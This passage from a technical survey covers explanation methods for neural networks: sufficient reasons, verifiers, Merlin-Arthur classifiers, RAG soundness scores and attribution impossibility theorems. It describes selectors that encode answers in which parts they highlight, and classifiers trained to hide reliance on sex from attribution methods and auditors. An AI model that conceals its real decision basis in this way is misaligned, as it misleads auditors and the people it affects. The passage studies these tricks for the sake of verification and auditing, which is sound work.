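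Checking even a single highlight is hard for standard neural networks. Running the network on a replacement for the hidden text quickly shows whether it changes the decision, but finding one that does may take exponentially long. A problem whose solutions are quick to check is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other such problem.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. A proposed answer isn't quick to check, because every replacement must be shown to preserve the decision. The problem has the form "is there a highlight of at most this size such that, for all replacements, the decision holds?", which puts it in a class called Σ₂ᴾ. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that it is among the hardest problems in that class for a standard type of network, including when inputs can take continuous values. With one fixed replacement, finding the smallest sufficient highlight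 is NP-complete.

The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger highlight is acceptable. For an input with n parts, finding a sufficient reason whose size is guaranteed to be within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. These are worst-case results, so a search may still be quick for a particular network and input.

The deletion algorithm is more manageable because it doesn't look for the smallest highlight. An image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible highlights, but the algorithm calls the verifier only 784 times. Each call can still be slow.

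### Smaller copies of the network

Running the verifier on a smaller network can speed up each call. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues merge internal units that behave similarly and widen the output ranges to allow for the resulting error. If a highlight is sufficient for the smaller network, it is provably sufficient for the original. If the check fails, they run the original network on the replacement that caused the failure. If that replacement also changes the original network's decision, the part has to stay marked. If not, they split some merged units and try again.

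They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table compares the method with running the deletion algorithm on the original network. The highlight sizes are averages when the search stopped at its time limit, which was 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Images | Time, original network | Time, smaller copies | Pixels marked, original network | Pixels marked, smaller copies |
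|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Given enough time, both methods return the same highlight. One is considerably faster, but almost three hours for one traffic sign is still too slow for most uses, and a 204-pixel highlight covers about a quarter of a digit image. Verifiers also don't yet scale to the largest current models.

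### Networks trained to mark their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output a highlight along with its decision. During training, the network runs a second time with the unmarked parts replaced. The training loss is

prediction error + λ × (failure to repeat the decision) + ξ × (size of the highlight).

The replacements can be a fixed baseline, random values, or values chosen by an attack designed to change the decision. The table shows the results.

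| Data | Replacement | Input marked | Highlights that preserved the decision | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | Attack | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB reviews | Mask tokens | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Mask tokens | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
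| SNLI sentence pairs | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

For text, producing a highlight took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 22 seconds for Anchors on IMDB. However, none of these results proves that the decision holds for every replacement, because an attack can miss one that changes it. The network's highlights for text are also long, covering about half of each film review when the replacements were random.

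The training brings back the risk of encoding, because the predictor learns from the selector's own highlights and the two share most of the network. With random replacements on MNIST, the network marked 0.65% of the pixels, or about five per image, and repeated its decision 99.1% of the time. Five pixels seem too few to identify a digit by their content. An evaluator like EVAL-X could test whether the network relies on a code.

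### Models that make the search easier

Another approach is to use a model whose structure makes the smallest sufficient reason easy to find. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each input feature and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

Suppose the decision is "positive" when the score is at least 0, and an input with four features scores 4.5. Unmarking a feature allows its value to change, which can lower the score by at most 4, 1, 1 and 2 for the four features respectively. If the deletion algorithm unmarks the first feature, the score can fall by only another 0.5 without changing the decision, so the algorithm has to keep the other three marked. If it starts with the smallest amounts, it can unmark the last three features, for a total loss of at most 4, and keep only the first.

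Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. They bound each feature's maximum loss, narrow the bounds until they can order the features, and then run a binary search for the point at which the decision becomes safe. This search calls the verifier on the whole model only about log₂ n times, although ordering the features can take many more calls on the small networks. The table compares their method with the deletion algorithm, which they ran with two feature orders.

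| Data | Features marked, smallest reason | Features marked, deletion | Time, smallest reason | Time, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3–16.6 | 36 s | 635–637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8–12.4 | 133 s | 408–474 s |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 | 9.5–15.6 | 318 s | 146–250 s |

They also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature. Sampling took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting highlights on the credit data and 25% on the loan data.

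But an additive model can't represent interactions, so it can't learn that "good" counts differently after "not". Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that allowing terms that depend on a small, fixed number of features makes finding the smallest sufficient reason Σ₂ᴾ-hard again.

One of the two ways they offer around this works when the interactions divide the features into small separate groups. It treats each group like a single feature and still finds the smallest sufficient reason. On the HELOC data, it marked 21% of the features in an average of 710 seconds, while deletion marked 55% to 62% and took about 3,000 seconds.

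Their other method uses a stricter test that lets each term of the sum use its own value for a hidden feature. Suppose feature 2 is hidden and appears in two terms. The terms are −2 and 3 if the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the decision doesn't change. The stricter test also allows −2 from both terms, for a total of −4, so it rejects the highlight. Any highlight that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. Across nine tabular datasets, this method was faster than deletion on eight but gave the smallest highlights on only four.

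### Several reasons for one decision

Even the smallest sufficient reason may not be the only one. Suppose a classifier outputs "negative" if a review contains both "too" (a) and "long" (b), or if it contains "horrendous" (c). The rule is then (a AND b) OR c. The review "Horrendous and too long" meets all three conditions. Suppose also that in the versions considered, each word either stays or is replaced by a neutral word.

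The two minimal sufficient reasons are {c}, because "horrendous" is enough by itself, and {a, b}, because "too" and "long" are enough together. The deletion algorithm finds {a, b} if it tries deleting c first, and {c} if it tries deleting c last. A reader who sees only one of these reasons could easily think that the other words don't matter.

Changing the decision requires replacing "horrendous" and at least one of the other two words, so the minimal sets whose change can flip it are {a, c} and {b, c}.

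The two collections determine each other. Every set that can flip the decision must share at least one part with every sufficient reason. Otherwise, someone could change that whole set while leaving a sufficient reason intact, and the intact reason would preserve the decision. Here, {a, c} shares c with {c} and a with {a, b}, and {b, c} shares c with {c} and b with {a, b}.

Another way to find the smallest sufficient reason is to collect the sets that can flip the decision and look for the smallest highlight that overlaps all of them. Refaeli and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind as one of their exact baselines.

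The duality also applies to the review of the film about Iran, where a selector highlighted "disappointed" although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the label. If the range of replacements includes "Hawaii", every sufficient reason must therefore include "Iran". "Disappointed" alone could pass a test that blanks out the hidden words, but it would fail one that requires the decision to hold for every allowed replacement.

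Most words don't have this status, and a text can have very many minimal sufficient reasons. If a classifier outputs "negative" when a review contains at least five of ten harsh words, a review with all ten has 252 minimal sufficient reasons, and each harsh word appears in exactly half of them.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, describe a method that can find several highlights for one decision. It hides each word with the same fixed replacement, the average of the words' numerical representations. The method hides one word at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduces the model's confidence least, until none remain. It then restores words in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold. The restored words are the first highlight. The method hides them and repeats the process on the rest of the text until the remaining words can no longer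 reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate highlights that each supported a positive prediction for aroma.

On the toy review, this method would find both {c} and {a, b}. But the highlights can't share words, so the method misses overlapping reasons. If the rule were (a AND b) OR (a AND c), the method might report {a, b} and then stop, because c is not sufficient without a. Carter and colleagues claim that the values responsible for a decision must lie within the reported collection, but here c would go unreported even though {a, c} is an equally good reason.

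Their method does handle default decisions sensibly, returning no highlight if the model would make the same decision with every word hidden. They also compared two kinds of neural network trained on the same beer reviews. Highlights that were sufficient for one network were typically not sufficient for the other, even though the two performed similarly. This suggests that the highlights carry information about the particular model as well as the reviews.

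### Choosing the range

The strongest guarantee requires the decision to hold even for replacements that nobody would write. In the ten-word review, the possible texts include "A good not with a clever plot and strong acting". If the decision has to hold for every such text, the highlight may have to mark almost every word, and the reader learns little. A change in the decision may also reflect how the model handles nonsense.

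Researchers usually respond by limiting how the hidden words can change. If the hidden words in the ten-word review can change only to words of similar meaning, "good" becomes a sufficient reason again. But the same restriction could hide the problem with the film about Iran. "Iraq" might be an allowed replacement for "Iran" while "Hawaii" is not, and if the classifier associates both "Iran" and "Iraq" with negative reviews, "disappointed" could count as a sufficient reason.

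For images, the usual restriction is that each unmarked pixel can change only slightly. In the attacks on MNIST by Bassan, Eliav and Gur, the limit was 0.12 on a scale that normally runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network still receives nearly all of the original digit, so a sufficient reason in this range shows which pixels must stay exactly the same when the others change a little. It doesn't show that the marked pixels would be enough by themselves.

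A narrow range can also make highlights too easy to verify. If no small change anywhere in the image can alter the decision, even an empty highlight is sufficient. This may have affected the MNIST results. Highlights from Anchors and from Carter and colleagues' method also survived the attack about 98% of the time, although neither method was designed for this test. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a verifier found that highlights from the same two methods were sufficient for only 25% and 22% of MNIST images. The networks and settings differed, so the gap doesn't show how many failures the attack missed. Running the verifier on an empty highlight would show how much of a pass rate comes from the marked pixels.

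The right range depends on the question. If the film's distributor wants to know whether a milder complaint about the running time would have changed the label, the range should include milder complaints. A sufficient reason that leaves the complaint unmarked would then prove that rewording it in any of those ways, with the marked words unchanged, would not have changed the label. It would not prove that the complaint played no part in the original decision, because the complaint might belong to another sufficient reason.

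## Testing highlights with an adversarial selector

For large networks, it takes too long to prove that no replacement for the hidden text changes a decision. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) offer a guarantee that takes less computation. They train a classifier alongside two selectors with opposite goals and measure two error rates on test data. They then use those rates to derive a lower bound on how much the highlights reveal about the right answer.

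The name comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true, and a good verifier rarely accepts a false one. Here the verifier is a predictor called Arthur, which receives only the highlighted parts of an input. Merlin is a selector that learns to pick parts that make Arthur output the right class. Morgana is a selector that learns to pick parts that make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur gets no information about which selector chose a highlight, and it can answer "don't know". Its training loss is

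(1 − γ) × (loss for not giving the right class on Merlin's highlight) + γ × (loss for giving the wrong class on Morgana's highlight),

where γ sets how much the second kind of mistake matters.

### Why encoding stops paying

Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could highlight the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur would always be right, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes the two classes. Morgana changes this in four steps:

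1. Morgana highlights the sky in a boat picture, and Arthur outputs "island".
2. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Merlin's old highlights now get "don't know" too, because Arthur can't tell them from Morgana's.
4. Merlin learns to highlight the boat or the island itself. Morgana can't copy this, since there is no island to highlight in a boat picture.

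Morgana also counters the dominant selector. In the earlier invented figures, 40 of the 100 reviews containing "disappointed" were positive. If Arthur treated the word as decisive, Morgana could mark it in those 40 reviews and get the wrong answer each time. Morgana can exploit default answers too. If Arthur outputs "negative" whenever it finds no praise, Morgana only has to mark a few neutral words in a positive review to get the wrong answer.

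Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on images of five handwritten digits. They measured how uncertain the digit was given only the highlighted pixels and compared that with Arthur's error rate. Without Morgana, Arthur made few errors even when the pixels revealed little, so he must have inferred the digit from which pixels were chosen. With Morgana, the gap between uncertainty and error rate disappeared, and Arthur made more errors when the highlights were small, as expected if he can rely only on what the pixels contain.

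Arthur also has to judge each highlight separately. In a related design called debate, the judge sees both sides' highlights together, and Wäldchen and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose a long chain of number pairs alternates between two classes, with (1, 2) in class A, (3, 2) in B, (3, 4) in A, (5, 4) in B, and so on. Except at the ends of the chain, each number occurs once in each class, so a single number doesn't reveal the class. But if Merlin always shows the smaller number, Arthur can be right every time by choosing the pair with the largest total that contains every number shown. For (3, 4), Merlin shows 3, and Arthur chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). Morgana can only add 3 or 4, which doesn't change the choice. If Arthur judged Morgana's highlight alone, Morgana could show 3 from (3, 2), and Arthur would choose (3, 4), which is in the wrong class.

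### Two error rates and a bound

The completeness error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to output the right class from Merlin's highlight, with "don't know" counted as a failure. The soundness error, ε_s, is how often Arthur outputs the wrong class from Morgana's highlight; "don't know" does not count as an error here. Each error is the rate for the class where it is highest.

The four two-word reviews from the discussion of encoding show why both completeness and soundness matter. The predictor got every answer right from the position of the kept word, so the completeness error is 0%. But Morgana could keep the other word in all four reviews and make the predictor answer wrongly every time, so the soundness error is 100%.

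The bound concerns precision. The precision of one of Merlin's highlights is the share of inputs with the same highlighted content that belong to the same class as the original input. If Merlin marks "horrendous" in a negative review, and 95% of reviews with that word in that position are negative, the highlight's precision is 95%. Anchors use a similar measure, based on how often the model makes the same decision rather than how often the true class is the same.

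Precision is hard to measure directly, because a passage long enough to settle the class will rarely occur in a second text. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision of Merlin's highlights is at least

1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one, so it is 1 for balanced classes. Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures whether a group of highlights can be spread over many inputs in one class and concentrated in a few inputs of the other. The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's ability to find usable highlights with Merlin's.

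Suppose both errors are 5%, the classes are balanced, and κ and α are both 1. At least 95% of positive reviews contain a highlight that Merlin uses to get Arthur to output "positive". At most 5% of negative reviews contain any of these highlights, because Morgana would use them to fool Arthur. So at most 5 / (95 + 5) = 5% of the reviews that contain one are negative. The reviews on which Merlin fails can lower precision by up to another 5 percentage points, so precision is at least 90%.

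The bound also gives a minimum for the average information a highlight provides about the class. With two balanced classes, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about an input's class before seeing the highlight. If precision is at least p, where p ≥ 0.5, highlights provide at least 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Both errors are 5% throughout the table.

| κ | α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
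|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.03 bits |

The same two measured error rates can therefore support a strong guarantee or almost none.

### Fish, fruit and κ

The argument above shows that Merlin's "positive" highlights are informative as a group, but each one could still be uninformative on its own. Wäldchen and colleagues show how this can happen, using 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits.

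| Class | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin marks a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can mislead Arthur, so the error rates with Merlin and with Morgana are both 1/7. But each fish, such as the trout, appears in one picture from each class, so its precision is 50%, the same as chance.

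Among the pictures that contain any fish, the trout is in every one from class B and in one of six from class A. The ratio of these two rates is κ = 6. With this κ, the lower bound on precision is 36%, which is correct but too low to be useful. Assuming κ = 1 would give a lower bound of 71%, which is higher than the actual precision.

Nobody knows how to calculate κ for realistic data. It can't exceed the number of possible highlights in a single input, but this limit is usually too high to be useful. If no review is longer than ten words and Merlin marks exactly one word, κ is at most 10, and an error rate of 5% guarantees precision of at least 60%. If Merlin can mark any two words, there are 45 possible highlights, and the guaranteed precision drops below 50%.

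Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that a large κ would rarely cause trouble in practice, because Merlin would have to find an unusual set of highlights during training that also worked on new inputs. This seems reasonable for an ordinary selector but is less reassuring if somebody designs the selector to exploit such a set.

### A weak adversary

The relative success rate, α, matters because Arthur's soundness error depends on how good Morgana is at finding mistakes. For each class, the rate is calculated on all inputs that contain a highlight Merlin uses successfully for that class. It is Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the other class divided by Merlin's success rate on those from the right class, and α is the lower of the two results. Morgana can miss some mistakes, as long as it finds Merlin's kind of highlight about as reliably as Merlin does.

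That can fail even if both selectors run the same algorithm. In one constructed example, each image in class A has a few coloured pixels whose values add up to a target, and a counterpart in class B contains the same pixels among many others. For class A, Merlin marks all the coloured pixels, and Arthur checks the total. To use the same highlight in class B, Morgana has to find which pixels add up to the target, a problem with no known efficient solution. Arthur can then classify perfectly from highlights that don't distinguish the classes.

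When data has few features, Morgana can try every possible highlight. The full census dataset described below has 14 features, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. With an exhaustive search, α no longer weakens the bound. A second theorem then also avoids κ, but only by leaving out some inputs. If the best possible Arthur fails on at most a share ε of inputs, there is a set containing at least 1 − ε of the inputs within which Merlin's highlights determine the class completely. In the fish-and-fruit example, this set is the 12 uncrowded pictures.

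### Trying to hide discrimination

Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to imitate an employer who wants to hire only men and hide it. Each record lists facts such as education, working hours and sex. Arthur had to accept men and reject women, and Merlin could highlight one fact per person. They removed "relationship" and "marital status", which strongly indicate sex, and added a penalty, β, for highlighting "sex".

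| Weight on soundness, γ | Penalty, β | Merlin highlights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Sex" | Discrimination succeeds openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | "Education" for men, "working hours" for women | Discrimination succeeds, but Morgana can swap the two |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "Sex" | Discrimination succeeds openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other facts | Accuracy falls to 0.45 |

In the two runs with γ = 0.67, soundness was at least 90%. Merlin could no longer use "education" as a code for men, because women's records also have an entry for education. It highlighted "sex" again when the penalty was smaller. The larger penalty kept it from highlighting "sex", but accuracy fell.

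The paper calls 0.45 close to chance and concludes that the discrimination stops. That conclusion needs more support, because Arthur can answer "don't know" as well as "male" or "female". If it had been right for 45% of the people and answered "don't know" for the rest, it would still have sorted almost half of them by sex without a mistake. The rate of wrong answers would show whether this happened.

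When the researchers put "relationship" and "marital status" back, Merlin hid "sex" and still achieved 71% completeness, mostly by highlighting "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, since "relationship" is informative about sex. But an auditor who only checked whether "sex" was highlighted would miss the discrimination.

Ordinary attribution methods offered much less protection. For each of six popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, the researchers trained a standard classifier on the same task, with a penalty on the weight that method gave to "sex". Each classifier was still about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for one without access to "sex", yet none of the six explanations gave "sex" much weight.

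### Checking the bound on digits

Small highlights on simple images do recur, so Wäldchen and colleagues could compare the bound with measured precision on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. One highlight from a 4 also fitted other images, 13 in all, and every one was a 4.

The bound stayed below the measured precision in every set-up. It was close for larger highlights but much too low for very small ones, partly because it uses the error rate of the worse class, and Arthur tended to do badly on one class when highlights were small. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana searched each test image directly, because this put Merlin at a disadvantage.

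Wäldchen and colleagues take these results as evidence for their assumption that κ and α are not far from 1. The evidence is fairly weak, because the bound allows for the worst set of highlights in the data. If Merlin happens not to use that set, a calculation that wrongly assumes κ = 1 will still come out below the true precision. The check also doesn't work for long highlights, because a highlight that fits only its own image automatically has a measured precision of 100%.

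### What the guarantee covers

If κ and α are as assumed, Merlin's highlights are guaranteed to be informative about the class on average, but individual highlights can be much less informative. Average precision is 90%, for example, if four fifths of the highlights determine the class completely and the other fifth are no better than a coin toss. The failures can also be concentrated in one group. If 4% of the applicants in each class belong to a minority, every highlight for that minority could be misleading while both error rates remain below 5%.

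Precision is also defined in terms of the data and the highlights, without reference to Arthur. If 95% of reviews containing "horrendous" are negative, the word has high precision whether or not a particular classifier uses it. Arthur does use the highlights, because it receives nothing else. But a hospital can't apply the guarantee to a diagnostic model it already has, so it would have to train and use a Merlin-Arthur classifier instead.

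High precision can also come from a misleading correlation. In one well-known image dataset, boats are nearly always on water, so highlighting water is informative about the class "boat". Morgana can't exploit this if few of the other pictures contain water, but the guarantee would not carry over to pictures of a harbour without boats.

The highlight is also not a summary, because Merlin receives the true class along with the input and selects parts that support it. His selection therefore depends on the answer and comes after it. A new input doesn't come with its true class, so in practice a predictor could classify the full text and give Merlin its decision, as in predict-select-verify. If that decision is wrong, Merlin must get Arthur to output a wrong class, as Morgana does. With both errors at 5%, Arthur would confirm 95% of right decisions and perhaps 5% of wrong ones, a likelihood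 ratio of 19 in favour of the decision being right. The ratio would be lower if the predictor tended to make mistakes on the inputs where Morgana succeeds. Even a high ratio wouldn't be evidence that the predictor reached its decision from the highlighted words.

### Concepts instead of pixels

The original experiments used small images and short lists of facts. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to larger images by having the selectors choose concepts. A separate, fixed model first scores each image on concepts that people can understand. Merlin and Morgana each select a few concepts, and Arthur classifies from those alone. Merlin selects from the scores without being given the label, which makes the system easier to use on new images.

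The paper reports better results than earlier concept-based and pixel-based systems on complex image datasets, and less reliance on misleading shortcuts. With more than two classes, it applies the bound to each class against all the others, so κ and α have separate values for each class. Turan and colleagues say these values can't generally be estimated, and they use the theory to motivate the design rather than report the bound as a measured result. They also couldn't measure precision directly for many concept models, because the exact scores seldom recur across images.

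Concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, but the concept model that scores them can make a highlight misleading. Its input is the entire image, so if its score for "boat" rises whenever there is water, highlighting "boat" conveys information about the water, much as BERT's representation of a selected word can contain information about unselected ones. Morgana won't necessarily expose this, since it can only choose among the concept model's scores.

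### Checking whether an answer came from a document

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model, here Arthur, answers a question using retrieved documents. To build Merlin's and Morgana's versions of a document, the researchers hide one sentence or word at a time and measure how the probabilities of Arthur's answers change. Merlin then hides the 60% of the document whose absence leaves the right answer most likely, and Morgana hides the 60% whose absence makes a wrong answer most likely. Arthur trains on both versions and on the complete document.

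Their score is 1 minus the uncertainty, in bits, that the two error rates leave. They calculate it using only questions that Arthur answers correctly from the complete document. Error rates of 10% each give a score of about 0.28. The table shows their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Each cell gives the figure after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

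| Model | Accuracy | Soundness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 80%, 83% | 26%, 90% | 0, 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 84%, 86% | 28%, 92% | 0, 0.35 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 84%, 86% | 24%, 92% | 0, 0.37 |

After ordinary training, the models answered wrongly about three quarters of the time when Morgana hid the evidence. Adversarial training largely fixed this without reducing accuracy, even though HotpotQA has no unanswerable questions from which a model could learn to abstain.

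The results were less consistent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For two of the three models, soundness after adversarial training was lower than before any training, falling from 91% to 85% for Qwen3. Some scores are also hard to explain. The smallest Llama model had 99% completeness and 91% soundness after either kind of training. The formula depends only on those two rates and would give about 0.55 in both cases, but the reported scores were 0.03 and 0.29.

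It is doubtful that these scores guarantee anything about the document. Deiseroth and colleagues assume that κ and α are about 1 and argue that serious imbalances are unlikely in this setting. The original theorem also requires two classes of input. Here, the two classes are the correct answer and every other answer. Every answerable question has a correct answer, so it isn't clear what the 1 bit of uncertainty refers to.

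Suppose a model has memorised that the capital of France is Paris and gives that answer whatever the document says. The paper counts a correct answer as sound, so the model makes no errors on this question with either Merlin or Morgana. A model that had memorised every answer in the test would get a perfect score of 1 without using the documents.

Parcalabescu's post on the website of the company Aleph Alpha, titled *Bounding Hallucinations* like the paper, closes this gap by requiring Arthur to abstain on Morgana's documents. It reports scores of 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings under this stricter rule. It also describes a test on 100 legal questions about a hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which could not be answered from the case file. A model with adversarial training recognised 20 of the 22 as unanswerable, while the same model without it recognised 11. The company ran this test itself,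 asked each question once and used files from a single project. The result is promising evidence that the training teaches models to abstain, but the test didn't examine whether any highlight was informative.

The theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes the score too high, because it misses mistakes and makes Arthur look sounder than it is. Parcalabescu also claims that a weak Morgana can only make the score too low, but that is the effect of a weak Merlin, which raises the completeness error. In the earlier table, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 cut the guaranteed precision from 0.90 to 0.60, so someone who kept assuming that α was 1 would report the higher figure. The score is calculated from two averages over a test set, so it can't show whether a particular answer came from its document, although the post suggests that it can apply to a single answer.

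### Explanations from an interested party

An employer, lender or insurer that explains its own decisions may want them to look fair. It can train a classifier that hides a protected characteristic from attribution methods, as in the census experiment. But it may not need to, because when several highlights are each sufficient for a decision, it can show the least embarrassing one without saying anything false about it.

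Soundness limits this by requiring reasons to apply consistently. Suppose an employer rejects women and highlights "no degree" as the reason, but hires men without degrees. Morgana can highlight "no degree" in those men's applications, and Arthur will wrongly output "reject". To keep the soundness error low, the employer needs a reason that seldom applies to the people it hired.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness, with an auditor running a separate Morgana. They would use the classifier's past decisions as the classes, so that the highlights have to be informative about what the employer actually decided. For such an audit to work, the auditor would need:

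- access to Arthur, including the ability to run it on any highlight the auditor chooses
- a representative set of past applications and decisions, along with the highlights Merlin selected for them
- a Morgana at least as powerful as the employer's Merlin, with the same limit on highlight size
- proof that the employer's real decisions come from Arthur reading Merlin's highlights, and not from another model
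- error rates for each group of applicants as well as the overall figures

The sample also has to be large. With 1,000 applications from each class, an auditor who wants 95% confidence has to add about 4.7 percentage points to each measured error. If both measured errors are 5%, the guaranteed precision drops from 0.90 to about 0.81, still assuming that κ and α are 1. The auditor can improve α by searching more thoroughly for mistakes, but has no comparable way to reduce κ, which depends on the data.

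Even after a successful audit, people still have to judge whether it is acceptable for the model to use the highlighted features. In the census experiment, "relationship" was informative because it is closely tied to sex, and Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature amounts to discrimination.

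## From a highlight to a claim about the model's behaviour

People who check a highlight usually want to conclude more than that the highlighted words were enough in one text. Suppose the classifier labels the film review negative, and "extraordinarily horrendous" passes verification because the classifier still outputs "negative" when all the other words are blanked out. A reader might then make claims of very different scope.

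| Scope | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| This input | "Extraordinarily horrendous" gets "negative" when the other words are blank | One run of the classifier, which verification already includes |
| Changes near this input | The label would stay "negative" if the reviewer had written "rather disappointing" | Runs on edited versions of this review |
| The model in general | The classifier relies on harsh adjectives and ignores words like "for" | Runs on a representative sample of reviews |

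Verification establishes only the claim in the top row, but most uses of highlights depend on the claims in the other rows. For example, the film's distributor wants to know whether a milder sentence would have changed the label, and a developer wants to fix a fault that affects many reviews.

### An attribution with the wrong sign

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with two of the most widely used attribution methods, a feature can have a positive score even though increasing it slightly would not raise the model's output. The first method, SHAP, averages how much the output changes when a feature joins different combinations of the other features. The second, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and adds up the output's response to each feature along the way. The baseline can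 be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection of inputs, such as the training data.

A model with one feature, f(x) = x² − x, has slope 2x − 1. At the input x = 1 the slope is +1, so raising x slightly raises the output. If the baseline is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, the average baseline output is (−0.16 + 1.44)/2 = 0.64. Because there is only one feature, both methods give it the whole difference between the output at x = 1 and the average baseline output. Its score is therefore 0 − 0.64 = −0.64, even though the slope is positive.

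Both numbers are correct. The slope describes what happens close to x = 1, while the score compares x = 1 with values further away. A different baseline gives a different score for the same function.

| Baseline | Average output at the baseline | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or −0.8, equally likely | 0.64 | −0.64 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1 |

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list five choices that can determine a score, including the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that studies should report these choices along with the scores. Without the baseline, for example, a reader couldn't tell what comparison the −0.64 in the table represents.

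### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. The reader has to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature within some distance of the input. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The reader knows the attribution scores and nothing else about this particular model, and uses some rule, possibly involving a coin toss, to decide whether to reject the null. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

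- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, for whichever model makes that probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

(The paper links specificity to type-II errors and sensitivity to type-I errors. The standard labels are the other way round, since rejecting a true null is a type-I error, but the slip doesn't affect the theorem.)

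A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 50% each. One who always rejects the null has 0% and 100%. The two always add up to 100% for someone who guesses, and the theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

This holds for any attribution method that satisfies two axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline. (Completeness in Merlin-Arthur classifiers is an unrelated measure, a success rate.) Linearity requires that, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms under mild conditions. So does the common version of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Bilodeau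 and colleagues expect, but don't prove, a similar result for the version that takes the visible features into account.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines further out. Ordinary neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute functions made of linear pieces, easily meet this last condition.

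The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. Suppose the input is x = 1, the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the baseline is 0. Both models below follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
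| Falling near 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 0.5 for both models. Any rule that uses only the score must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, r, for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the other features can contribute nothing without affecting this feature's score.

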